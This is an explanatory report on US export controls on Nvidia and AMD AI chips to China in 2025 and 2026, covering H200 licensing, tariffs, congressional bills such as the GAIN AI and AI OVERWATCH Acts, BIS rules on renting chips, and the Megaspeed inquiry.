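The prospect of revenue did not override every objection to chip sales. In October 2025 Trump left Blackwell out of his talks with Xi, although a share of Blackwell sales to China could have been worth far more than a share of H20 sales. Such a deal may come up again, because Huang told lawmakers that Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government wanted 25% of those Blackwell sales.

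In interviews in October and December 2025, Sacks argued that selling older chips to China would take customers from Huawei, a case that did not depend on the payments. A 25% charge makes that harder. Nvidia can add the duty to its price, which makes Huawei's chips more attractive, or absorb it and earn less from the market Sacks wanted it to win. The Tax Policy Center warned in 2025 that a levy would give China another reason to make its own chips. It also expected more smuggling, since smugglers avoid the charge as well as the licence. According to Huang and Teter, the bargaining over the H200 rate was between Trump and Huang.

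### What the government had collected by December 2026

According to Gooding, Teter testified that Nvidia had shipped few H20s under the new licences and had paid the government no share of the revenue. Teter spoke only for Nvidia, so his testimony does not show whether AMD paid anything on the MI308.

The H200 tariff cannot have raised much either. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" of the chip to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August Nvidia still expected no data-centre revenue from China, as Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*. Teter said in December that shipments had since stopped after a relatively small number. Each $100 million of chips would have raised $25 million in duty, so the Treasury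 received far less than the billions analysts had discussed.

Dong was still urging someone to sue in January 2026, two weeks after Trump imposed the tariff. The first sworn accounts of the bargaining came from a congressional inquiry rather than a lawsuit. The House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Select Committee on the CCP questioned Huang and Teter on consecutive days in December, mainly about chip smuggling and Nvidia's compliance with export controls. Huang answered "I do not recall" 138 times, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026).

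White House lawyers had contacted both men's legal teams beforehand. The White House lawyers urged Huang to be "thoughtful" about disclosures that might affect foreign policy or national security, but confirmed that Trump did not plan to assert executive privilege, the president's right to keep some communications confidential. Teter's lawyers also received an instruction about the privilege, though he said it had not limited his answers. Meeks has called for documents and further testimony from Nvidia, its board and senior administration officials.

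## Congress's attempts to limit chip sales, 2025 and 2026

In the Export Control Reform Act, Congress left licensing to the president and BIS. Lawmakers who objected to the H20 and H200 decisions could protest, as they did in letters in July 2025, but they could not stop a sale without passing a new law. Trump could veto that law, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

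Supporters of strict controls therefore tried to put their proposals into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets defence policy. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). A president who dislikes one provision must accept it or veto the whole bill. Trump vetoed the bill in 2020, and Congress overrode the veto.

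| Bill | Main effect | Leading sponsors | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | American buyers come before Chinese ones | Banks (R), Warren (D) | Negotiators dropped it from the 2025 defence bill |
| SAFE Chips Act | No loosening of chip limits for 30 months | Ricketts (R), Coons (D) | Not passed |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Congress can review chip licences; temporary Blackwell ban | Mast (R), Banks (R) | Agreed for the 2026 defence bill |
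| Chip Security Act | Location or inventory checks on exported chips | Cotton (R), Huizenga (R), Foster (D) | Agreed for the 2026 defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | BIS can control the renting of chips | Lawler (R) | Passed the House in January 2026 |
| MATCH Act | Tighter limits on chip-making machines | Members of both parties | Agreed for the 2026 defence bill |

### How the GAIN AI Act would have worked

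The GAIN AI Act came closest to becoming law while Sacks was in office. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren proposed it in September 2025 as an amendment to that year's defence bill. Under the text in the Congressional Record (2025), a company that wanted a licence to sell advanced chips to China or another country under a US arms embargo would have had to:

1. publish the terms of the sale, including price and quantity
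2. give American buyers at least 15 business days to ask for some or all of the chips on the same terms
3. put those buyers ahead of the foreign customer
4. certify that it had no backlog of American orders for the same or comparable chips, did not expect the sale to create one or to reduce production for Americans, and was not offering foreigners better terms.

BIS would have had to refuse any application without this certification. For example, if Nvidia wanted to sell 10,000 H20s to Alibaba and an American startup asked for 2,000 of them, the startup would get its chips and Alibaba would get at most 8,000. But if other American customers were still waiting for comparable chips, Nvidia could not sell Alibaba any. The act would have mildly favored American buyers when chips were plentiful, but come close to banning these exports when chips were scarce.

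The amendment's speed and density tests resembled those in the 2023 rule, which had not covered the H20. To include the H20, the sponsors also covered any chip with memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, about a third of the H20's. The amendment also included a non-binding recommendation that the Commerce Department refuse licences for any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, which would include the H200.

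The certification would also have applied to sales to any country that US intelligence judged to be hosting, or planning to host, a military or intelligence facility linked to an embargoed country. That could have affected the Gulf deals. In 2021 the press reported that US officials suspected China of building a military facility at a port in the UAE.

### The argument over a shortage

Banks presented the measure as "America First" policy. He said it would secure American dominance in AI at home before companies sold critical technology to adversaries, and that it would not restrict exports to allies, according to *Jim Banks’ AI Chip Legislation Opens Rift Between China Hawks, Industry Leaders* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2025). Tom Cotton, the third-ranking Senate Republican, endorsed it for a similar reason. Warren put more emphasis on small businesses and startups, which she said should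 not have to wait behind China's technology giants.

The case for the bill depended on a shortage of chips in the United States. Jensen Huang had seemed to confirm one when he told investors that "everything is sold out". Nvidia later said he had meant rented computing power, not chips, according to Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*. The company called the bill an attempt "to solve a problem that does not exist" and denied that H20 sales affected its supply of other products.

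Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies disagreed, arguing that there had been more buyers than chips since 2022, so any extra chips for China would have left fewer for customers elsewhere. Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, pointed out that Nvidia could use the same factories and components to make Blackwell chips for Americans.

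Allen and McGrail were right about newly made chips, but not about the H20s that Nvidia already had in stock. If no American buyer wanted those at the offered price, the first-refusal step would have allowed their sale to China, but the backlog condition could still have blocked it. A law that only gave Americans first refusal would have been easier to defend as a response to a shortage. The stricter version made more sense as a way to keep chips from China, which was also what its sponsors wanted.

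Nvidia compared the amendment with the diffusion rule. The comparison had some basis, because the amendment would have required a licence for exports to most countries outside three lists of favoured ones. But it set no national caps, and most of those countries would not have faced the certification requirement.

### What Sacks and the companies did

By late September Sacks was urging Senate Republicans to remove the measure, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The administration worried that the measure would undermine its plan to sell American technology around the world and conflict with its recent agreements on chip sales to China. Officials also warned that the extra requirements would drive foreign buyers to other suppliers, according to Mintz's *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions* (2025). Sacks argued, as he had for the H20, that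 keeping Chinese companies dependent on American chips mattered more than limiting sales.

The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions* reported that some officials asked why Congress needed to act when the Commerce Department could already control exports. The objection was weak, since the sponsors knew the department had that power and had proposed the bill because it was using it to let H20s go to China.

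The Senate passed its defence bill on 9 October by 77 votes to 20. The GAIN AI Act was part of a package of amendments to the bill that leaders considered uncontroversial, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The vote therefore shows that few senators objected to the chip measure strongly enough to hold up the defence bill, but not that 77 would have voted for the measure alone.

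The House had passed its own defence bill a month earlier by 231 votes to 196. Akin's *House Advances NDAA With AI Provisions* (2025) notes that the bill omitted the GAIN AI Act, the Chip Security Act and the Remote Access Security Act. The GAIN AI Act's supporters now had to get it through negotiations between the two chambers. John Moolenaar introduced a House version on 31 October. It exempted trusted American companies that met security standards from some requirements, according to LegisTrack's *GAIN AI Act of 2025*. Six senators, three from each party, introduced a stand-alone Senate bill on 6 November, according to the U.S. Congress' *Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025* (2025).

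The leading AI companies had said little in public. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), which had asked Senate leaders to keep the measure, told Transformer that Nvidia could "move you to the back of the line". He gave no example of Nvidia doing this.

The split in the industry became clearer in November, when Microsoft publicly supported the bill and officials at Amazon's cloud business privately told Senate staff that they did too. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also backed it, while Meta and Google took no position, according to Business Recorder's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia’s exports to China, WSJ reports* (2025). Amazon and Microsoft, like Nvidia, had a commercial interest in the outcome. They were among Nvidia's largest customers and would have moved ahead of Chinese buyers under the bill. The exemption in Moolenaar's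 version would also have suited companies with large data centres abroad.

The same report said that Trump had not taken a position. By then, Sacks had been lobbying senators against the measure for about two months. A week later, White House officials were asking members of Congress to reject it, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025). This is one of the clearer cases of Sacks publicly taking a side before the president did, although he may have known what Trump thought.

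### Why negotiators left it out

On 3 December Huang met Trump and then Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee. He told reporters that he wanted to ensure "American companies have the best and the most and first" (Brown, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators*). The bill he opposed had the same stated purpose. He also said that China would not accept chips that Nvidia had deliberately weakened.

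The senators were divided over the talk with Huang. Mike Rounds of South Dakota called it "very healthy" and thought Nvidia understood that export controls mattered for security. John Kennedy of Louisiana stayed away because he did not consider Huang an objective source of advice on selling chips to China. Warren complained that Huang was lobbying Republicans in secret.

The same day, news broke that lawmakers had kept the GAIN AI Act out of the final defence bill. TTNews' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* called this a massive win for Nvidia and noted that the White House had lobbied on the company's side. A year later, Banks claimed that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the act.

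The GAIN AI Act's absence from the House bill made it easier to drop, but that does not fully explain why Congress dropped it. A proposal to restrict American investment in Chinese technology was also in the Senate bill but not the House one, and a source familiar with the talks was confident that it would survive, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025). Congress did include investment restrictions in the final act. Nvidia and the White House both strongly opposed the GAIN AI Act, and their efforts overlapped so much that Sacks's influence is hard to separate from Huang's.

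Trump approved H200 sales on 8 December, five days after the news. The Senate passed the final defence bill on 17 December, according to the Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Passes the NDAA, Codifying President Trump’s “Peace Through Strength” Agenda* (2025).

### The SAFE Chips Act

Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, introduced the SAFE Chips Act on 4 December 2025. For 30 months, the bill would have required the Commerce Department to refuse licences to sell China, Russia, Iran or North Korea any AI chip better than those they could already buy. After that, the department would have had to brief Congress a month before loosening the rules.

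The bill directly challenged the "sliding scale" that Sacks defended, because it would have kept the limit fixed. It was simpler than the GAIN AI Act because officials would not have had to judge whether Americans were waiting for chips, but it was also less flexible. If Huawei had caught up with the H20 within a year, American companies would still have been unable to offer anything better. Moolenaar's proposal to allow chips slightly ahead of China's best was meant to avoid this.

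Trump announced his H200 decision four days after the bill was introduced. Passing the bill would then have meant reversing the president's new policy, and Congress did not pass it.

### Sacks and the AI OVERWATCH Act

Brian Mast, a Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, responded to the H200 decision with the AI OVERWATCH Act, which he modelled on the rules for arms sales. The bill would require the Commerce Department to tell Congress before licensing advanced chips for China and other adversaries, and would give Congress 30 days to block the licence.

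Sacks attacked the bill on X in mid-January 2026, replying "Correct" to a user who had posted that "Never Trumpers" and former Obama and Biden staff were behind it and wanted to undermine Trump's authority.

This argument was about the bill's supporters, not its contents. It was also a poor description of Mast, the bill's sponsor, who supported Trump. Some former Biden officials did favour strict controls, but so did Cotton, Banks and Moolenaar. The complaint about Trump's authority was fairer, because the bill was meant to give Congress a say in decisions that the president could make alone.

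Mast argued that advanced chips should get the same oversight as other military technology. On 21 January his committee approved the bill 42 to 2, with one member voting present. Most of the committee's Republicans voted for a bill that the president's AI adviser had called an attack on him. The margin exceeded the two-thirds needed to override a veto, although a committee vote is a poor guide to how the whole House would vote under pressure from Trump.

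To block an arms sale, Congress must pass a resolution that the president can veto, and it has never stopped a sale that way. In 2019 Trump vetoed resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and the Senate failed to override him. A similar procedure for chips would give lawmakers warning and a chance to bargain, but a determined president could usually still go ahead. The later version of the bill dealt with this for the best chips by adding a temporary ban.

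### Tracking chips, renting them and making them

Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in the Senate in May 2025, and Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, led the House version. Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the two leaders of the House committee on China, supported it. Tracking chips under the bill would help officials enforce export controls whatever happened in trade talks. Krishnamoorthi had wanted to keep the controls separate from those talks.

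As Faisal describes the latest version, the Commerce Department would have to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. One way to check a chip's location is to time its response to a message from a trusted server. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond and has to go both ways, so a chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,000 kilometres of it. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would take at least 45 milliseconds.

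A dummy server might fool an inspector who only counts racks, but it could not send the response that a location check expects from a real chip. Location checks cannot show who is using a chip, however, so they would not stop a Chinese company from renting one in Malaysia.

Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, wrote the Remote Access Security Act to regulate the renting of computing power. Existing law covers goods and technology that cross a border or change hands, and BIS had long advised that renting out computing power was not in itself an export. The bill would let BIS control remote access as well. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026.

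BIS's November 2026 rule on renting uses the bureau's existing powers to control the export of chips to foreign data centres. This approach cannot cover chips that stay in the United States. Nanos and colleagues pointed out in December that Chinese companies could still legally build data centres there and use them from abroad. The AI OVERWATCH Act now also includes language backed by Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, on remote access to overseas data centres.

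The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment from companies such as ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to adopt matching controls. Negotiators softened the part on servicing, so ASML could still repair restricted machines in China with American permission. ASML expected about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

Of the six bills, the MATCH Act best fits what Sacks said he wanted, because it would limit how many chips Huawei could make. Marco Rubio told senators in June 2026 that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to keeping the American lead, according to ABC News.

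### The 2026 defence bill

In July 2026, four months after Sacks left his post, senators agreed to put the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts into the new defence bill. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) credits Senator Banks with securing the AI OVERWATCH Act. Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reports that the Chinese embassy warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026).

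Nvidia and AMD asked the administration to help remove or weaken the chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). Democrats worried that Trump might make concessions on chips directly to Beijing. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that Warren and two other Democratic senators held a news conference in September to press him on his meeting with Xi.

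The sponsors had also counted on OpenAI. In March 2025 the company told the administration that it supported "strict export controls" on China. *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia* (Stan, 2026) relays a Politico report in which congressional aides and lobbyists said the company had stopped pushing for them by October 2026. One aide called its position "a bit more fuzzy". A policy framework OpenAI published in June had one line on strengthening export controls and did not mention China.

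OpenAI had reasons to avoid a quarrel with Nvidia, which had invested $30 billion in the company in February and agreed in August to guarantee up to $105 billion for a data centre in Ohio. One lobbyist gave a different explanation, that nobody wanted to challenge the president. The unnamed sources are more reliable on what OpenAI stopped doing than on why it stopped. Anthropic, by contrast, supported several of the bills and left a technology trade group in September because the group was trying to soften them.

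A scandal at Nvidia then helped the bills more than OpenAI's silence had hurt them. Huang resigned in November after admitting to an affair with a woman reportedly linked to Chinese intelligence, and the company reinstated him 11 days later at Trump's urging. CNA's *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported that on 12 November House Speaker Mike Johnson said there was a growing consensus in Congress on limiting chip exports to China. The affair made Nvidia's advice less welcome to lawmakers, though it was not evidence about how much computing power China should have.

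The administration still preferred not to change the law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of the existing controls that "we just need them enforced", and saw no need for further limits on older Nvidia chips (Stanciuc (2026), in *Bessent on AI chip curbs*). Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, wanted a defence bill without chip provisions because he thought they would harm the American industry (Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*). BIS had not been enforcing the existing rules well, which weakened Bessent's argument. The Chip Security Act, at least, was meant to help BIS enforce them.

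Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the bills for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to put them in the defence bill, and Scott's was the last approval needed. Warren supported all three. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, and the GAIN AI Act had been dropped at the same stage a year earlier.

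If the provisions survive, Nvidia will be unable to sell Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and Congress will have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The ban would change little at first, because the administration already refuses to allow Blackwell sales there, but it would stop Trump from offering the chips in a deal with Xi. If he signed the bill in December, the minimum period would end in mid-2028. By then Blackwell would be at least one generation old, and a future administration could offer it to China for the same reasons Sacks gave for the H200.

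## Licences, shipments and new restrictions in 2026

On 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a regulation to implement Trump's December 2025 announcement. By 11 May, BIS had approved sales to Chinese companies of almost 880,000 H200s and comparable AMD chips, but very few of them reached China. Later in the year, the government tightened the rules on Chinese companies renting American chips or buying them through foreign subsidiaries.

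### The January rule

BIS kept the licence requirement for the H200 but replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. This review applies to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The H200 is well within both limits, with a TPP of 15,840 and bandwidth of 4,800. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, at about 20,900 and 6,000, so BIS may have set the limits to include it. The proposed B30A would have been too fast to qualify. The rule also covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States, which excludes new models designed for China.

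The ceiling is more than four times the 2023 limit of 4,800. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the change in a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026): "Export controls should evolve with changes in technology, while protecting national security." This is close to the sliding scale that Sacks had defended, but the new limit is also fixed, so BIS would need another rule to let China buy a better chip.

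To get case-by-case review, an exporter has to certify that:

- the sale will not delay any American order for its advanced chips, or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for Americans
- China will receive no more than half as much computing power from that model as American customers have received since it went on sale
- no military, intelligence or weapons user will get the chips or remote access to them
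- the buyer screens its customers, protects its site and names any customers from China and seven other places who will rent the chips
- an independent American laboratory will test samples from every shipment before it leaves the United States.

Only exports from the United States qualify. Shipments from other countries still face a presumption of denial, so the H200s have to pass through the United States, where importers pay the 25% tariff. The presumption also still applies to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so Alibaba could get an H200 more easily in Hangzhou than in Singapore.

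The first condition resembles the GAIN AI Act, which the White House had helped defeat a month earlier. The act was stricter because it would also have given American buyers the right of first refusal. But if Nvidia could use the same factories to make Blackwells for Americans instead, it would struggle to meet a strict reading of the January condition with newly made H200s. The condition's effect depends largely on how closely BIS checks what exporters certify.

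In the second condition, the government said publicly for the first time how many chips could be sold to China, which Sacks had left open. If American customers had received a million H200s, for example, Nvidia could send China up to 500,000. The limit would rise slowly once American customers had moved on to Blackwell.

BIS also barred Chinese cloud companies from passing on model weights trained on the chips to any user not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop a company such as Alibaba from training a model on licensed H200s and publishing the weights for anyone to download, as leading Chinese developers often do. It is hard to see how BIS could enforce this inside China, and Beijing would not have welcomed a requirement for Chinese cloud companies to give the US government lists of their customers.

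### Sacks leaves the AI czar's post

Sacks confirmed on 26 March 2026 that he had stepped down as AI czar, telling Bloomberg that he had "used up" the days allowed to a special government employee. He stayed on as co-chair of the president's science council with Michael Kratsios. Mitchell reported that the White House had announced the council's members, including Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on 25 March. Sacks said he could now make recommendations on "an expanded range of technology topics", according to DL News' *President Trump’s crypto czar is stepping down*. The council can advise the president on chips but has no authority over licences.

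The newsletter Wyde reported that the White House would not appoint a replacement for Sacks. The closest thing to a successor is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In October Trump put Clayton in charge of a new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, according to the Washington Examiner. But Clayton has a different job and took on the task force more than six months after Sacks left, so calling him the next AI czar would be misleading.

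Several departments already shared the work on chip exports. Kessler continued to run the licensing system, and the Treasury Department and National Security Council wrote the November rule on renting chips.

### Who received approval to buy

Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee and sponsored the AI OVERWATCH Act, released the licensing figures on 19 November 2026. Licence applications are normally confidential, but the Export Control Reform Act allowed him to publish them. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls this the most detailed disclosure in the Export Control Reform Act's history.

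By 11 May 2026 BIS had approved 879,868 chips across 21 applications, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million, so BIS had approved about a quarter. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the main buyers:

| Buyer, including subsidiaries | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
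|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | none listed |
| DiDi, a ride-hailing company | none listed | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou, a video app | none listed | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | none listed |
| BYD, a carmaker | 4,000 | none listed |

These companies account for 572,000 of the chips. The number 75,000 appears seven times, which suggests that officials limited how many each buyer could get from each supplier. ByteDance and Tencent could double their allowance by ordering from both suppliers.

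The approved chips, about a quarter of the request, would have equalled at least 880,000 H100s, since an H200 is about as fast as an H100 and an MI325X is somewhat faster. Huawei's estimated output for 2025 was equivalent to at most 150,000 H100s. In December 2025, Chris McGuire had warned about the effect of selling China three million H200s in a year, and within about five months the companies had asked to sell more than that. The request came from sellers, so its total of 3.4 million may overstate what Chinese companies would have bought.

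The Defense Department has identified Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD as having ties to the Chinese military. The January rule bars sales to military users, but BIS applies its own definition and evidently did not think these companies met it. The committee also alleged that Nvidia had proposed to sell some chips through "possible chip-smuggling fronts". Nvidia told PBS News that its limited H200 shipments were "legal and authorized".

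### Why so few chips arrived

The tables that Mast released mark every approval "Approved, not shipped". On 24 February, David Peters, who oversees export enforcement at the Commerce Department, told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By the time Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, the department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chip, but Nvidia had still delivered none.

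The first few chips arrived by mid-July. Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July that a "very small quantity of chips" had gone to China, "so it's trivial". Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, understood this quantity to include Hong Kong. Approvals continued. On the day Kessler testified, Reuters reported that a unit of the Chinese telecoms company ZTE was among the latest buyers approved.

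In November, H200s were piling up in Hong Kong because Beijing was holding back its own approvals, according to *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026). US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips had already cleared US controls. On 17 November, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped selling licensed Hopper chips to China.

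Washington and Beijing were both responsible for the delay. Nvidia said the American review had taken "more than half a year", which would explain most of the wait until July. The chips in Hong Kong suggest that Beijing was responsible for the delay after that. Nvidia's reason for stopping altogether in November is less clear, because by then it also faced intense scrutiny in Washington.

In December 2025, Sacks said that China was rejecting the H200. The reports he relied on described limits on purchases, but the events of 2026 came closer to what he had said. Beijing still let a few chips in, and its reluctance is weak evidence of what Chinese companies wanted. If the number of restricted chips that ended up in China was even half what Nanos and colleagues estimate, far more arrived without a licence than with one.

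### The report about Kessler

On 19 November, the day Mast published the figures, Stanciuc relayed a report by The Information that Kessler had pressed BIS staff in recent months to approve H200 exports quickly. The report cited three people with knowledge of the matter, two of whom said he had sometimes told staff to approve sales over other departments' objections.

The report would not by itself show that Kessler broke the rules, because Commerce can overrule other departments, subject to appeal. But a rushed review would undermine the safeguards in the January rule, which depend on officials checking what exporters certify.

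The allegation seems at odds with Nvidia's complaint about a slow process and with BIS approving only a quarter of the chips requested. These accounts may cover different periods, since the tables end in May and the sources were describing recent months. In response to Mast's release, BIS said it had a "long track record of transparency with Congress" about these licences and that the January rule imposed significant security requirements.

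### Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad

While officials were approving H200s for China, some of them worried that Chinese companies had been buying Blackwells elsewhere. A company such as Alibaba could have bought Blackwell servers through a subsidiary in most countries outside China, according to *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The gap came from the way the administration had dropped the Biden diffusion rule:

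1. In November 2023, BIS began requiring a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company itself was.
2. The diffusion rule of January 2025 moved this requirement for the most powerful chips into its new worldwide licence requirement.
3. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. Sellers could now argue that the older requirement had lapsed with it, at least in countries that had needed no licence before.

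The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rejected that argument on 31 May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. It reasoned that the requirement was older than the diffusion rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule had never covered it. This makes sense legally, but BIS took a year to explain it. A formal repeal in 2025 could have settled the matter at once.

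BIS added that "bona fide operators of data centers" who otherwise followed export rules could keep using chips they already had, until further notice. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted that BIS had not defined a bona fide operator. The allowance could therefore cover companies that only claimed to be confused as well as those that had bought Blackwells in good faith.

Republican Bill Huizenga, who led the House version of the Chip Security Act, attacked this at the July hearing. He asked Kessler why Chinese companies could keep Blackwells they might have obtained "through either smuggling or other loopholes". Kessler replied that companies without licences should report their own violations. Huizenga called the answer "a frickin' circle", according to Shepardson and Freifeld. He overstated the part about smuggling, since smugglers do not follow export rules and so would not qualify.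 He had a point about loopholes, because BIS insisted that the purchases had always needed a licence but let the buyers keep the chips.

Kessler also told the committee that the diffusion rule was not "worth replacing", Shepardson and Freifeld reported. In May 2025, the Commerce Department had promised to replace it.

### The rule on renting chips

The guidance did not address Chinese companies that rented chips. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley.

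BIS largely closed this route on 19 November 2026. A new rule requires a licence to supply the chips if the seller knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H200s, or fewer than five of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks. The rule still does not treat renting as an export.

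Suppose a Japanese company orders 2,000 H200s. The rule would work as follows, based on the account by Morrison Foerster:

1. If the company plans to rent 700 of the chips to ByteDance, the total is about 11.1 million TPP. That is below the threshold, so the seller needs no licence under this rule.
2. If it plans to rent out 800, the total is about 12.7 million. A seller who knows this needs a licence, even though Japan is an ally.
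3. Splitting the 800 chips between two sites doesn't help if the sites are linked and share their work, because BIS counts them together.
4. If the company signs up ByteDance only after the chips arrive, the change of use itself needs a licence.
5. A data centre that already provides this much computing power to Chinese companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise it may "face future export restrictions".

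The rule makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that picks videos or products to show people. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS could still change the details.

A Chinese company could try to stay under the threshold by renting 750 chips from each of ten unconnected data centres. This might work for running finished models, but it would work poorly for training a large one, because training needs the chips to exchange data constantly. Enforcement also depends on what sellers know about their customers' tenants, and a tenant can hide behind a shell company.

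The new licence requirement is rather odd in combination with the January rule. BIS had approved 75,000 Nvidia chips for ByteDance to install in China, where American officials would have little control over them. Those chips have about 99 times the computing power that ByteDance could rent from a data centre in Japan without needing a licence. The requirement is easier to defend for Blackwells, which Chinese companies could rent abroad but not import.

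The rule affected the market quickly. Nanos and colleagues relayed reports that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had paused loans for some projects. Some operators may also face legal risk, as Morrison Foerster warned that BIS had made "significant but contestable" legal claims about earlier deployments that served Chinese companies.

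BIS had been working on the rule before the political crisis over Nvidia peaked. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics. Some of the strongest criticism concerned Megaspeed, a company in Singapore.

### Megaspeed and the inquiry into Nvidia

Megaspeed bought Nvidia chips, housed them in Southeast Asian data centres and rented computing power to Chinese companies. Renting was legal at the time. The authorities were investigating whether any of the chips had gone to China, which would have required a licence. Jensen Huang briefly resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, after scrutiny of his relationship with a former head of Megaspeed.

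ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) summarises a timeline published by the Commerce and Justice departments. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents inspected Megaspeed's sites with the Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Singapore has confirmed that it investigated possible false declarations about servers sent through its territory to Malaysia.

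Also in June 2025, Sacks argued that inspectors could simply count the server racks. The Megaspeed inspections did not settle where the chips had gone, and the departments were still investigating 17 months later. They have not established that any chips were diverted, and in their joint statement they referred only to criminal conduct that "may have occurred".

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed the Commerce Department for restricting Megaspeed's supply of Nvidia chips too late. Trump suggested that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, may have held off to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. Reuters had reported in June that the department had delayed adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker ChangXin and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List because the administration wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

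After the private interviews in early December with Huang and Tim Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, lawmakers said the two men's accounts differed. Huang then testified publicly on 3 December to the Senate Banking Committee, where senators asked him about chip smuggling, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

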